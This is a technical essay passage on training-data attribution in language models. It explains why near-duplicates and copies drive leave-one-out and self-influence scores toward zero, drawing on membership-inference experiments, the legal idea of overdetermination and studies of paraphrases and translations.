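The models in the 2021 study were small and trained for 60 epochs, although they began to overfit after about five. Developers usually train large language models for far fewer epochs. Sixty passes over one document may teach a model nearly everything in it, leaving little for a second copy to add. Such training resembles the coverage model more closely than a single pass does, so copies may reduce self-influence less in commercial training than they did in the study.

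Liu and colleagues came closer to commercial conditions in another experiment. They found 200 news passages with natural near-duplicates in CC-News, a collection of news pages from the web, and fine-tuned 128 copies of Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on each exact passage once or not at all. They removed exact duplicates, and most of the remaining near-duplicates shared at least half of their five-token sequences with the corresponding passage.

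The results are AUC scores. AUC is roughly the probability that a model trained on the exact passage predicts it better than a model that was not, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding near-duplicates to the training data lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.75, which means the exact passage was harder to detect but still detectable.

The near-duplicates were easier to detect than the passage. Among models that had not trained on the exact passage, those trained on its near-duplicates could be told apart from those trained on neither with an AUC of 0.98. An auditor who used models trained on none of this text to set a threshold for 1 percent false alarms wrongly concluded in 99.7 percent of cases that the exact passage had been in the training data. These errors reflect the same rise in the performance of OUT models that lowers self-influence.

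These results support the earlier ones with natural text, a larger model and a single exposure, but they use a different measure. AUC depends on the size of the passage's effect relative to the variation between models, so a tiny effect can have a high AUC if that variation is even smaller. The fall from 0.87 to 0.75 therefore does not show how much self-influence declined, and it cannot be compared with the fall from 1.410 to 0.495 in the GPT-Neo experiment. The models were also still fine-tuned on a small dataset rather than trained from scratch on a web-scale one.

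### Finding copies by the ratio of influences

Low self-influence alone does not show whether a record has copies, so Meeus and colleagues divided the largest influence on each record by the second largest. This ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records, because the record itself influenced the model's prediction far more than any other record did. It averaged 1.3 for records with near-duplicates. In the example they plotted, the five largest influences came from the record and its four near-duplicates.

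The ratio works because copies have nearly the same effect on a target. Two exact duplicates with equal chances of entering the training set must have equal influence on their shared text, so the ratio is 1 however small the two influences are. For the same reason, the ratio cannot distinguish a pair from a cluster of forty. The figure of 9.1 also depends partly on chance. For a unique record, the second-largest influence is the highest of 1,499 noisy estimates, most of them for unrelated records, and training more models would probably lower that maximum.

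The researchers then tried the ratio on natural data. They took 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained 1,000 image classifiers for 30 epochs each. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it. The next five images in the ranking also had a visible near-duplicate as their most influential neighbour.

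CIFAR-10 contains many near-duplicate images. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports using image-matching software to remove 5,275 duplicates from the training set. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) lists 286 duplicates between the test and training sets and reports that none in CIFAR-10 are exact, so a search for identical files would have missed them all.

Six correct cases from the top of a ranking do not show how many near-duplicates the ratio misses or how often it gives a false alarm. Restricting the search to images with above-median self-influence excludes ratios of two near-zero numbers, which would be mostly noise. It probably also excludes the images with the most copies, because they have the lowest self-influence.

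A training example's large influence on a target can indicate a copy if the target has only one in the training data. In the image experiments of *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, when a training image had an influence above 0.4 on a test image, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. If the training data had contained several near-duplicates of a test image, they would have shared the influence, and each might have had an influence below 0.4.

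### Why image classifiers show a stronger effect

Copies seem to replace one another more completely in image classification than in language modelling. Liu and colleagues added eight slightly transformed versions of selected CIFAR-10 images to the training data. For the images that were easiest to detect before the copies were added, the separation between models that had and had not trained on the original fell from 0.55 to 0.11, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before.

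Adding the copies also raised the classifiers' margin, which measures how strongly they prefer the correct class. The margin rose by 5.45 in the OUT models, which had not trained on the original, but by only 3.10 in the IN models, which had, so the gap between the groups narrowed. In a separate run with 64 models, keeping or dropping the original made no detectable difference to accuracy or margin when the eight near-duplicates were present, which is close to a direct measurement of a near-zero leave-one-out score.

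The decline followed roughly the same curve as the ridge example. With a penalty of about 3.5, the curve accounted for 74 percent of the variation across different numbers of copies. With eight copies, it gives a gap about 11 percent of the original size.

The difference from language models may lie in the task. A classifier needs only enough evidence to choose the right class, and a few similar images can supply it. A language model has to predict every token, and further repetition can keep raising the probability of the exact sequence. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the same news items, once to classify them by topic and once to predict their text, with paraphrases as the copies. With the paraphrases present, the AUC for detecting the exact item was 0.53 for classification and 1.00 for text prediction. The contrast is partly due to the low AUC for classification even without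 paraphrases, 0.61, which left little room for a drop.

### Repeated facts and attribution methods

All these measurements required hundreds of models or a controlled choice of training data. In practice, researchers usually have one model and estimate influence from its gradients. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on repeated facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 differently worded documents, and the methods had to find those documents.

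The researchers measured recall, which is the share of the $N$ documents stating a fact that are among the $N$ documents with the highest scores. With 50 facts in the data, random scores would give a recall of 2 percent however many documents state each fact. But recall for TRAK, which approximates influence with compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. Recall for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian in the influence formula, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A simple keyword search did well throughout.

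One cause of low measured influence is that the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. When the model is 99 percent sure of the token that states a fact, the factor is 0.01, and that token adds almost nothing to the document's score. Repetition tends to make a model surer of a fact, so the documents that taught it may end up with small gradients. Averaging over all the tokens in a document then reduces that token's contribution further.

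Yu and colleagues removed the factor and scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. With fifty documents per fact and additional misleading documents, these changes raised the recall of a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00. The facts were as redundant as before, so the low recall had come from the method, not from a lack of usable evidence in the model. But recall only measures how many of the documents that state a fact are found, so a method with perfect recall can give high scores to fifty documents whose leave-one-out scores are all close to zero.

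## What a near-zero score does and does not show

Suppose that a model can recite a passage and that the training page $x$ contains it. If the leave-one-out score of $x$ is close to zero, it is tempting to argue as follows:

1. Removing $x$ and retraining left the recitation unchanged.
2. If the model had learned the passage from $x$, removing $x$ would have changed the recitation.
3. Therefore, the model did not learn the passage from $x$.

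The conclusion follows from the two premises. The second premise is reasonable for a text that occurs only once, because the model could not have learned the exact wording anywhere else. It is false when the remaining copies are enough for the model to learn the text. For the taxi article on forty websites, applying the argument to each page would imply that the model learned the article from none of them.

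The first premise can also be wrong, because a single pair of training runs, or an estimate made without retraining, may show no change even though $x$ has an effect. Sometimes the conclusion is true because the model never learned the passage.

### Two fires and one house

Philosophers and lawyers call this problem overdetermination. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), an outcome is usually defined as overdetermined when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for it. In the standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone.

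To decide whether someone caused a harm, courts usually ask whether it would have happened but for that person's act. Suppose two fires destroy a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Under the but-for test, neither fire was a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, judges find this absurd and hold each person who culpably started one of the fires liable. A leave-one-out score is a but-for test for training data, except that it measures the size of the difference instead of giving a yes or no.

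The philosopher David Lewis, who defined causation by what would have happened without the cause, called such cases "useless as test cases" because he thought people have no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reply that almost everyone else firmly regards each fire as a cause.

In 1959 the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a weaker requirement. A cause need not be necessary for the outcome, as long as it is necessary to complete some set of conditions that is sufficient for it. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, developed this idea into the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a formal version. Event $A$ is a cause of $B$ if there is a set $S$ of events such that

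- every event in $S$ actually occurred, and $A$ is one of them;
- $S$ is sufficient for $B$;
- $S$ without $A$ is not sufficient for $B$.

For the first fire, $S$ contains that fire, oxygen, dry fuel and a standing house. The second fire also occurred, but $S$ does not have to include it.

Suppose the training data contain two copies of an article and one copy is enough for recitation. Let $S$ consist of the first copy, all the unrelated documents and the training procedure. A model trained on those documents recites the article. If we remove the first copy from $S$, no text of the article remains and the model cannot recite it. The first copy therefore passes Wright's test. The second copy passes for the same reason if we put it in $S$ in place of the first. Both copies are causes of the recitation, although each has a leave-one-out score of zero.

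The test also works when a model has to see a text several times. Wright and Puppe discuss three votes for a motion that needs only two. No single vote is necessary or sufficient, but each is necessary in a pair with one of the others. Suppose a model needs eight exposures to an article and trains once on each of forty pages that contain it. Any eight of the pages, together with the unrelated documents, are enough, but seven are not. Every page belongs to such a set of eight, so every page passes the test.

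*AUDITA* (2026), which presents a method for tracing harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, connects Wright's test to removal experiments. If adding a factor never undoes the outcome, a factor passes the test exactly when it belongs to a minimal set whose joint removal prevents the outcome, where "minimal" means that putting any one member back would restore the outcome. If two copies are each sufficient, the minimal set is the pair. If there are forty pages and the threshold is eight exposures, any thirty-three pages form a minimal set, because removing them leaves seven.

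Minimality prevents the mistake, criticized by Wright and Puppe, of removing a group of conditions together and then counting every member as a cause. If we remove a soup recipe along with both copies of the article, the recitation stops. Minimality excludes the recipe as a cause because putting it back does not restore the recitation.

### Objections to counting every copy

Some defenders of the but-for test accept that no single fire was a cause. The philosopher John Mackie held that the two fires together caused the damage but neither did individually. By the same reasoning, a model could learn an article from a cluster of pages without learning it from any one of them. Wright and Puppe call this view illogical. Retraining cannot settle the dispute, because both sides expect removing one copy to change nothing and removing all of them to change a lot. If Mackie is right, the conclusion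 of the tempting argument is true of each page but not of the pages together.

Another way to keep the but-for test is to describe the outcome in more detail. Under the commentary to the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, the test is whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did. For a language model, this would mean measuring the exact probability of the passage instead of whether the model recites it. Removing one of forty copies would then usually change that probability, but so would removing almost any other document. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same objection to the legal test, since describing the outcome in enough detail seems to make everything a cause of everything else.

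*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* objects that Wright's test leaves the word "sufficient" undefined. Researchers who can retrain a model could define it, for instance by counting a set of documents as sufficient if at least 95 percent of models trained on it recite the passage. A higher percentage may require more copies. The test also gives only a yes or no, so a copy that is one of two gets the same answer as a copy that is one of forty.

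Early copies of a passage may cause most of what a model learns from it. Once the model predicts the passage almost perfectly, later copies produce very small gradients and hardly change the model. Leave-one-out scores do not distinguish early copies from late ones, and neither does removing all the copies together. This matters for finding out which copy changed the parameters in a particular run, but less for questions about the dataset, since another run would use the copies in a different order.

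### When zero is the right answer

A near-zero score correctly shows that deleting one document would have almost no effect on the model's output. Suppose a website owner asks a developer to remove a page and retrain, hoping that the model will stop reciting an article. If thirty-nine other sites carry the article, the retrained model will still recite it, and the owner should know this before making the request.

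Wright and Puppe distinguish between who caused an injury and who should be held responsible for it. One accepted reason for limiting responsibility is that the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway, through something nobody is responsible for. A page can therefore count as a cause under Wright's test, and its near-zero score can still be relevant to what, if anything, its owner is owed.

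Zhang and colleagues want common text to score low. They draw on psychologists' distinction between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as grammar and facts, and episodic memory, which holds particular events. They would like language models to have semantic memory and avoid episodic memory. Earlier researchers used rules of thumb to discard frequent strings before looking for memorized details, and self-influence makes those rules unnecessary.

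The number of copies is an imperfect guide to whether a text is general knowledge. A news investigation that appears on forty sites is as specific as one on a single site.

### Noise between training runs

Random variation between training runs can hide a real effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating the result of training as a probability distribution. Removing an example shifts this whole distribution. The shift in the average outcome, called mean influence, is the leave-one-out score averaged over many runs.

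Earlier researchers had often found almost no correlation between influence estimates and the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute this to noise. They removed different examples, retrained with many random seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices), and compared the results with predictions from unrolled differentiation, which traces an example's effect through every training step. The predictions had close to zero correlation with individual runs but correlated clearly with averages over seeds. They also prove that influence functions approximate the same shift in outcomes even when the loss is not convex, if training settles at a local minimum and several other conditions hold.

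Using the same seed for both runs does not solve the problem. Removing one example can move later examples to different training steps, and a small change early in training can lead to a very different final model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this by deleting 5,000 CIFAR-10 images chosen with influence estimates. Accuracy improved more, on average, when they averaged the estimates over ten seeds than when they used a separate estimate for each seed.

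Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If a model's loss varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average difference over $n$ independent pairs of runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For an effect of $\sigma/10$ to be twice its standard error, $n$ must be about 800, which means 1,600 training runs for a single document.

A smaller check is feasible with small datasets. *LoRIF* (2026) took 1,024 text sequences from Wikipedia and chose 50 at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the sequences and 50 models that each left out one of the chosen sequences, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting parameters and data order, which can cancel some of the noise. If the runs had been independent, 50 pairs would have been enough to detect effects of about $0.4\sigma$.

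If thirty-nine copies of an article remain in the training data, removing the fortieth has almost no effect, so averaging over more runs only makes it clearer that its score is close to zero.

The average outcome can also stay nearly the same while the spread of outcomes changes. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between retrained models. They recommend also measuring the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. Removing a copy of an article might likewise make recitation less consistent between runs without changing the average much, though this is a conjecture.

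### Shared patterns without copies

Much of what a language model learns does not come from any particular document. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the influence of every training document on a randomly chosen news article from the validation set, all the influences were close to zero. They attribute this to models learning patterns that many training examples share. For example, a model can learn when to use "himself" and "herself" from thousands of unrelated sentences, so removing one sentence makes no difference.

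This is also redundancy in the broad sense, because other data supply what the missing sentence supplied. But there may be no identifiable group of copies to remove. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes work by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training data. Models still learned to handle the construction, because the data contained related ones. But another study the paper cites found that models learned the grammar of invented words from direct examples and not from indirect evidence. How well models learn a pattern without its clearest examples therefore has to be tested case by case.

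### Text the model never learned

The score is also low when a model predicts a text badly even after training on it. Zhang and colleagues found low self-influence for the hardest documents, many of which were badly formatted or contained foreign languages. Even the models trained on these documents could not learn them well. Documents of intermediate difficulty had the highest scores.

Zhang and colleagues also add the IN and OUT accuracies to tell hard text from easy text. In the earlier invented example of a widely copied article, the accuracies were 0.99 and 0.98, which sum to 1.97. A garbled table might have accuracies of 0.06 and 0.05, which differ by the same amount but sum to only 0.11. A low sum suggests that the model never learned the text, but a high sum does not prove that copies exist, because formulaic text is also easy to predict.

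### Errors in the estimate

Most attribution scores for large models are estimates, and a near-zero estimate can be wrong. Influence functions assume that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train neural networks to that point. The usual fixes make the Hessian invertible but move the estimate away from the leave-one-out score. The simplest of the three methods they tested omits the Hessian and compares gradients directly.

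Sindlinger and colleagues also scale every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones do not dominate the ranking. The resulting scores measure similarity between gradients. They may be useful for finding relevant documents, but a low score does not mean that the loss would hardly change after retraining.

Copies can also cause estimation errors, as they did with the repeated facts that Yu and colleagues tested. A near-zero score may then reflect both real redundancy and a poor estimate.

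### Telling the causes apart

Four checks help identify the cause of a near-zero score. The table gives the results to expect if there is only one cause.

| Cause | Repeated runs | Extraction | Spread of influence over other examples | Removing suspected copies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Average stays near zero | Often succeeds | A few similar high scores if the cluster is small | Performance falls |
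| Noise between runs | Average becomes distinguishable from zero | Either result | Ranking changes between sets of runs | No larger effect than removing $x$ alone |
| Shared pattern | Average stays near zero | Succeeds only for common wording | No example stands out | Little change |
| Text never learned | Average stays near zero | Fails | No example stands out | Little change |
| Estimation error | Retraining shows an effect that the estimate missed | Either result | Ranking depends on the estimator | May show an effect that the estimates missed |

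Extraction takes the least compute of these checks because it requires only the trained model. If the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage verbatim, it must have learned the passage, since general patterns are unlikely to explain the exact wording. If repeated runs also give $x$ a score near zero, other copies are the most likely cause. Failed extraction is less informative, because a model can learn much of a text without being able to reproduce it.

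Leave-one-out scores from the full dataset don't distinguish copies from unrelated documents, since both are near zero. Measuring how influence spreads over other examples requires models trained on random subsets. Meeus and colleagues used a compact measure of this spread, the ratio of the two largest influences. The ratio works badly for large clusters, where each copy's influence may be too small to measure. Zhang and colleagues saw no relationship between documents when the estimated influence was below 0.02. For large clusters, a text search is a better way to find the copies.

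The most direct check is to remove all the suspected copies together. The resulting models should be compared, over several seeds, with models trained after removing the same number of unrelated documents. Adding up individual scores cannot replace this test because, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the sum ignores interactions between examples.

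Sindlinger and colleagues used group removal to check where a model had learned a grammatical rule or a fact. They trained one model on all the data and another without the sentences that contained the rule or fact. They attributed the learning to those sentences only if the first model ranked the correct test sentence above every incorrect alternative and the second did not.

If a model trained without the copies a researcher found still recites the passage, the researcher may have missed some copies, or the model may be able to reconstruct the passage from looser matches and common patterns. Which explanation is more likely depends on how much a text could differ from the original and still count as a copy in the search.

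## How alike two documents must be to stand in for each other

Anyone searching a corpus for duplicates has to decide how much two texts can differ. Lee and colleagues set an edit-similarity threshold of 0.8 and Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 0.7, but neither group based its threshold on measurements of how well one text replaces another in training. Researchers have since measured this for small edits. There is less evidence for paraphrases, and only indirect evidence for translations.

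### Changing a few tokens

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a French-English language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 100 public-domain books. They first used a larger model, Llama 2, to generate 100 sequences of 100 tokens each, and inserted ten versions of each sequence at random places in one of the books. One version was the original, and in each of the other nine they replaced a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens with words that fitted the context. The model trained on each book once.

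The researchers then tried to tell the 100 planted originals from 100 similar sequences not in the books. For each sequence, they divided the fine-tuned model's loss by Llama 2's loss to correct for some sequences being easier to predict than others. A low ratio suggests that the sequence was in the training data.

They summarized the results with the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen planted sequence has a lower ratio than a randomly chosen absent one. Random guessing again gives 0.5. These scores compare many sequences in the same model, whereas the AUC scores from Liu and colleagues compared many models on the same passage.

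| What accompanied the original | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nine exact copies | 0.90 |
| Nine variants, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| Nine variants, 8 tokens replaced | 0.84 |
| Nine variants, 16 tokens replaced | 0.78 |
| Nine variants, 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| Nothing | 0.59 |

Replacing four tokens lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.87, a drop not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores, which had standard deviations of about 0.02 when the researchers resampled the sequences. Even variants with a third of their tokens replaced made the original easier to detect than it was on its own.

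Nine exact copies raised the AUC by 0.31, from 0.59 to 0.90, and nine variants with four changed tokens raised it by 0.28, or 90 percent as much. Because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and rises more slowly as copies accumulate, nine rather poor substitutes could still produce most of the increase. Each variant may therefore be worth much less than 90 percent of a copy.

### How many exact copies a variant is worth

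In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) later solved this problem by expressing the effect of variants as a number of exact copies. They trained models with the original planted one to ten times and recorded the AUC each time. They then trained a model on the original and its variants, and looked up how many exact copies would have given the same AUC. The exact duplicate equivalent, $\rho$, is the number of exact copies that each variant is equivalent to. A variant with $\rho = 1$ has the same effect as an exact copy, and one with $\rho = 0$ has no effect. At $\rho = 0.65$, nine variants have the same effect as about six exact copies.

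In the four models the researchers compared (GPT-Neo, Gemma, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2), $\rho$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 with 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 with 50 replaced. It fell gradually between these points, so the data show no natural threshold at which a text stops being a duplicate.

The researchers also kept all the original tokens in order and inserted random ones between them. In GPT-Neo, $\rho$ was 0.83 with one random token after every 20 original ones, and still 0.70 with ten. When they instead scattered the same 20-token pieces separately through the training data, so that the model could not learn which piece followed which, $\rho$ was 0.48. The difference suggests that the model learned connections across the random tokens. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism makes this possible, because it lets a model give little weight to irrelevant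 tokens, but they have not tested this.

Changing the order of tokens had a larger effect. Reversing the relative order of only 10 percent of token pairs lowered $\rho$ to about 0.53. Two articles that contain mostly the same sentences in a different order may therefore replace each other less well than their shared vocabulary suggests.

These results changed little with model size, but the largest GPT-Neo model had only 2.7 billion parameters. All the models had also finished their main training before the experiment, which added a single pass over fewer than nine million tokens of books. Shilov and colleagues leave open whether larger models trained from scratch would rely more on meaning and less on shared tokens.

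### What this implies for removing the original

In both studies, the original was present whenever its variants were. The experiments therefore measured how much the variants added to the original, not how much the model would lose if the original were removed and the variants were kept. To estimate that loss from the measured gain, we need to know how performance rises with the number of copies.

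The ridge example provides a simple one. With a penalty of 1, a model trained on $m$ copies predicts $m/(m+1)$. Suppose that the variants of a text are together worth $e$ exact copies. Removing the original then lowers the prediction by

$$\frac{e+1}{e+2} - \frac{e}{e+1} = \frac{1}{(e+1)(e+2)}.$$

The table applies this to an original with nine variants, so that $e = 9\rho$, using the values of $\rho$ for GPT-Neo.

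| Variants | $\rho$ | Worth in exact copies | Fall if the original leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1 | 9 | 0.009 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 | 5.9 | 0.019 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 | 1.7 | 0.100 |
| Unrelated texts | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

In this calculation, nine texts that each share only half their tokens with the original reduce its leave-one-out score to a fifth of what it would be without them. Enough poor substitutes can therefore make a text nearly redundant. The figures depend on the curve and on the assumption that $\rho$ stays the same when the original is absent, so only the direction of the effect is reliable.

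The average can also hide which tokens still depend on the original. Shilov and colleagues usually replaced different tokens in each variant, so at any position most of the variants with 10 replacements still had the original token. On template pages, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes that the researchers found, the differences are always in the same places, so the other pages do not help the model learn the name of any one commune. Replacing tokens at the same positions in every variant made little difference to $\rho$, because $\rho$ depends on the loss over the whole sequence.

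### How common near-duplicates are

In the 2024 study, Shilov and colleagues also looked for near-duplicates in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They used a version that omits the copyrighted parts and keeps about 80 percent of the original. They sampled 2,000 sequences of 100 tokens, each of which appeared verbatim between 32 and 1,024 times, and searched for sequences of the same length that differed in a few tokens.

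Almost 15 percent of the sampled sequences had at least one near-duplicate with a single token changed, and almost 30 percent had one with at most four changed. For 10 percent of the sequences, near-duplicates with up to four changes outnumbered the exact copies. These figures are lower bounds, because the researchers searched only among sequences that occurred at least twice. The figures apply to text with many exact copies, not to a typical passage in The Pile.

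*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* used repeated sequences from The Pile to measure how extraction rises with the number of copies. If the sequences with the most exact copies also had the most near-duplicates, the near-duplicates caused part of that rise.

In the 2026 study, Shilov and colleagues found more near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed documents that closely resembled one another. Similar passages can survive this removal if the documents containing them otherwise differ. The researchers chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and estimated the number of near-duplicates by scanning 5 percent of the collection. The average sequence had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits (token insertions, deletions or replacements) and more than 20,000 within 50 edits.

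In their experiments, variants within 14 edits had a $\rho$ between 0.6 and 1. At 0.6, the 4,000 closest near-duplicates would have the same effect as 2,400 exact copies, more than the 1,000 actual ones. This is a rough estimate, because nobody has measured $\rho$ with thousands of variants, but it suggests that for heavily repeated text, an exact-match search can miss more than half of what keeps leave-one-out scores low.

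### Counting near-verbatim text as part of the training data

If near-duplicates can do most of the work of an exact copy, it matters less whether one exact wording was in the training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, build this into their definition of membership. For a sequence $s$, they choose a distance measure $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and define

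$$\mathrm{membership}_\varepsilon(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } D \text{ contains a sequence } y \text{ of the same length with } d(y, s) \le \varepsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, only an exact match counts as a member. Cooper and colleagues consider this too brittle for language models, because a different tokenization or a small change in syntax would make a text a non-member even though the model had trained on its content. They therefore call near-duplicates "functionally members".

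A language model can sometimes produce a real text because it is predictable, without having memorized it. Cooper and colleagues use the definition to separate the two cases. They compare the probability of a suspected training text with the probabilities of similar texts that were not in the training data. If $k$ of the $N$ control texts have a probability at least as high as the suspected text's, the test statistic is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. A small value means that predictability alone is an unlikely explanation. With 99 controls, none of which reaches the suspected text's probability, the value is 0.01.

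The controls matter most for short passages. When the researchers prompted OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, to complete Wikipedia passages, it reproduced ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24 percent as often as ones that were.

If a control text is absent from the training data but a near-duplicate is present, the model might give the control a high probability because it memorized the near-duplicate. The control would then be useless as a measure of predictability, and it would make real memorization harder to detect. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the training data contain nothing within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a control. A text that passes their test counts as a near-verbatim member, but the model may not have trained on that exact wording.

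Under this definition, deleting one of forty slightly different versions of an article leaves the article's membership unchanged. The definition cannot identify which version the model learned from.

Whether two documents count as near-duplicates depends on the chosen distance measure and tolerance. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* gives examples of the rules developers use. OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters when evaluating GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens when evaluating Llama 3. Two unrelated pages with the same copyright notice could match under either rule, but one could replace the other only for predicting the notice. The researchers recommend choosing a definition that suits the consequences one cares about. For attribution, what matters is whether the model would behave the same way without the document.

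### Paraphrases

If models mainly stored meaning, paraphrases would be good substitutes for the original even when they share few tokens with it. Shilov and colleagues tested this in the 2026 study by using three language models to paraphrase the planted sequences and measuring $\rho$ in GPT-Neo.

| Model that wrote the paraphrases | Tokens shared with the original | Four-token runs shared | $\rho$ |
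|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 37 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56 | 16 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 29 | 0.34 |

The paraphrases that kept the most of the original wording did best, and were worth about a third of an exact copy. Variants with 15 tokens replaced at random were worth 0.43 of an exact copy, even though the replacements often made them nonsensical. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the models mostly remembered specific tokens rather than the texts' shared meaning.

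A second test held the number of changed tokens constant. With 10 tokens replaced, $\rho$ was 0.54 if the new tokens were random and 0.65 if they fitted the context. Meaning therefore made some difference, but less than replacing five more tokens, which lowered $\rho$ from 0.65 to 0.52. In the 2024 study, the same researchers found that replacements that fitted the context improved memorization, and they called coherence important. The later study also found an effect, but a much smaller one than that of shared wording.

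The comparison with random replacements may slightly understate the role of meaning. Replacing 20 of 100 tokens at random gave the same $\rho$ as the GPT-4o paraphrases, 0.34. By my calculation, a document altered this way keeps on average about 39 of the original's 97 four-token runs, compared with 29 in the paraphrases. The paraphrases reached the same $\rho$ with less shared wording, which could be because they share the original's meaning or because random tokens damage the context around them.

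The values are also low partly because membership detection depends on how well the model predicts the exact wording of the original, which paraphrases change. Paraphrases might replace the original much better if the target were a question about its content. The GPT-2 experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests this, since paraphrases hid the presence of a news item from a topic classifier but not from a model trained to predict its text. In the two-vector example, too, the effect of removing a near-duplicate depended on which of its features the target had.

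Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that a text from GPT-2's training data still contributed significantly to the model's performance on a complete rewrite of that text that kept only its topic. They conclude that some owners of training data deserve a share of royalties even when a model's output does not resemble their work.

Their scores come from gradients computed during training, not from retraining. Each time the model trains on a text, the simplest version of the method takes the dot product of the text's gradient and the target's gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate, and adds the result to the text's score. The result estimates how much that training step lowered the loss on the target. A high score for a rewrite therefore means that training on the original helped the model predict the rewrite at the time. The model might have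 done just as well without the original, because other texts might have given the same help. With forty copies, each would get credit for its own training steps, even if removing any one made no difference.

The shared topic also complicates the interpretation, because two independently written articles on the same subject use many of the same names and terms. Training on one can help with the other even if neither is a paraphrase.

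### Translations and gradients

A Chinese translation shares almost no tokens with its English original, so if the two replace each other in training, it must be because they share a meaning. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in the gradients of models of different sizes.

They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a collection of educational web pages with most duplicates removed, and translated them into Chinese, French and German. They also made versions with small surface changes, such as dropping 5 percent of the words or capitalizing every other letter. For each document and each altered version, they calculated the gradient of the loss with respect to all the model's parameters. They then measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients and compared it with the similarity for pairs of unrelated English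 documents.

In the weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents, and sometimes less similar. Language and capitalization affected the direction of the gradient more than content did. In more capable models, the gradients of translations were consistently more similar to those of their originals than the gradients of unrelated documents were. The same change happened during training, and larger models reached a given level of separation in fewer steps.

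The reason this matters for redundancy follows from the first-order effect of a training step. Suppose that the model takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a text $x'$. The loss on $x$ then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(x)^{\top} \nabla L(x').$$

If the two gradients have the same length and a cosine of $c$, a step on the translation lowers the loss on the original $c$ times as much as a step on the original would. When $c$ is close to 1, the two steps are nearly interchangeable.

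Kazdan and colleagues use this idea to define duplicates by their effect on a model. Two documents are effective duplicates, for a model with parameters $\theta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, if

$$\cos\big(\nabla L(x; \theta),\, \nabla L(x'; \theta)\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the cosine must be at least 0.95. The same two documents can be effective duplicates for a large model but not for a small one, or become effective duplicates partway through training. Effective duplication therefore depends on both the documents and the model, whereas edit distance depends only on the documents.

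Being more similar than unrelated documents is a much weaker condition than being effective duplicates. If translations had a gradient cosine of 0.3 with their originals and unrelated pairs all had cosines below 0.2, the cosine would separate the two groups perfectly. But if the gradients had equal length, a small step on the translation would reduce the loss on the original less than a third as much as the same size step on the original. Even at a cosine of 0.95, when both gradients have length 1, the part of one gradient that the other does not share has a length of about 0.31. A target that depends on that part could have a sizeable leave-one-out score.

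The cosine also describes only one moment in training, whereas the parameters, and with them the gradients, change at every step.

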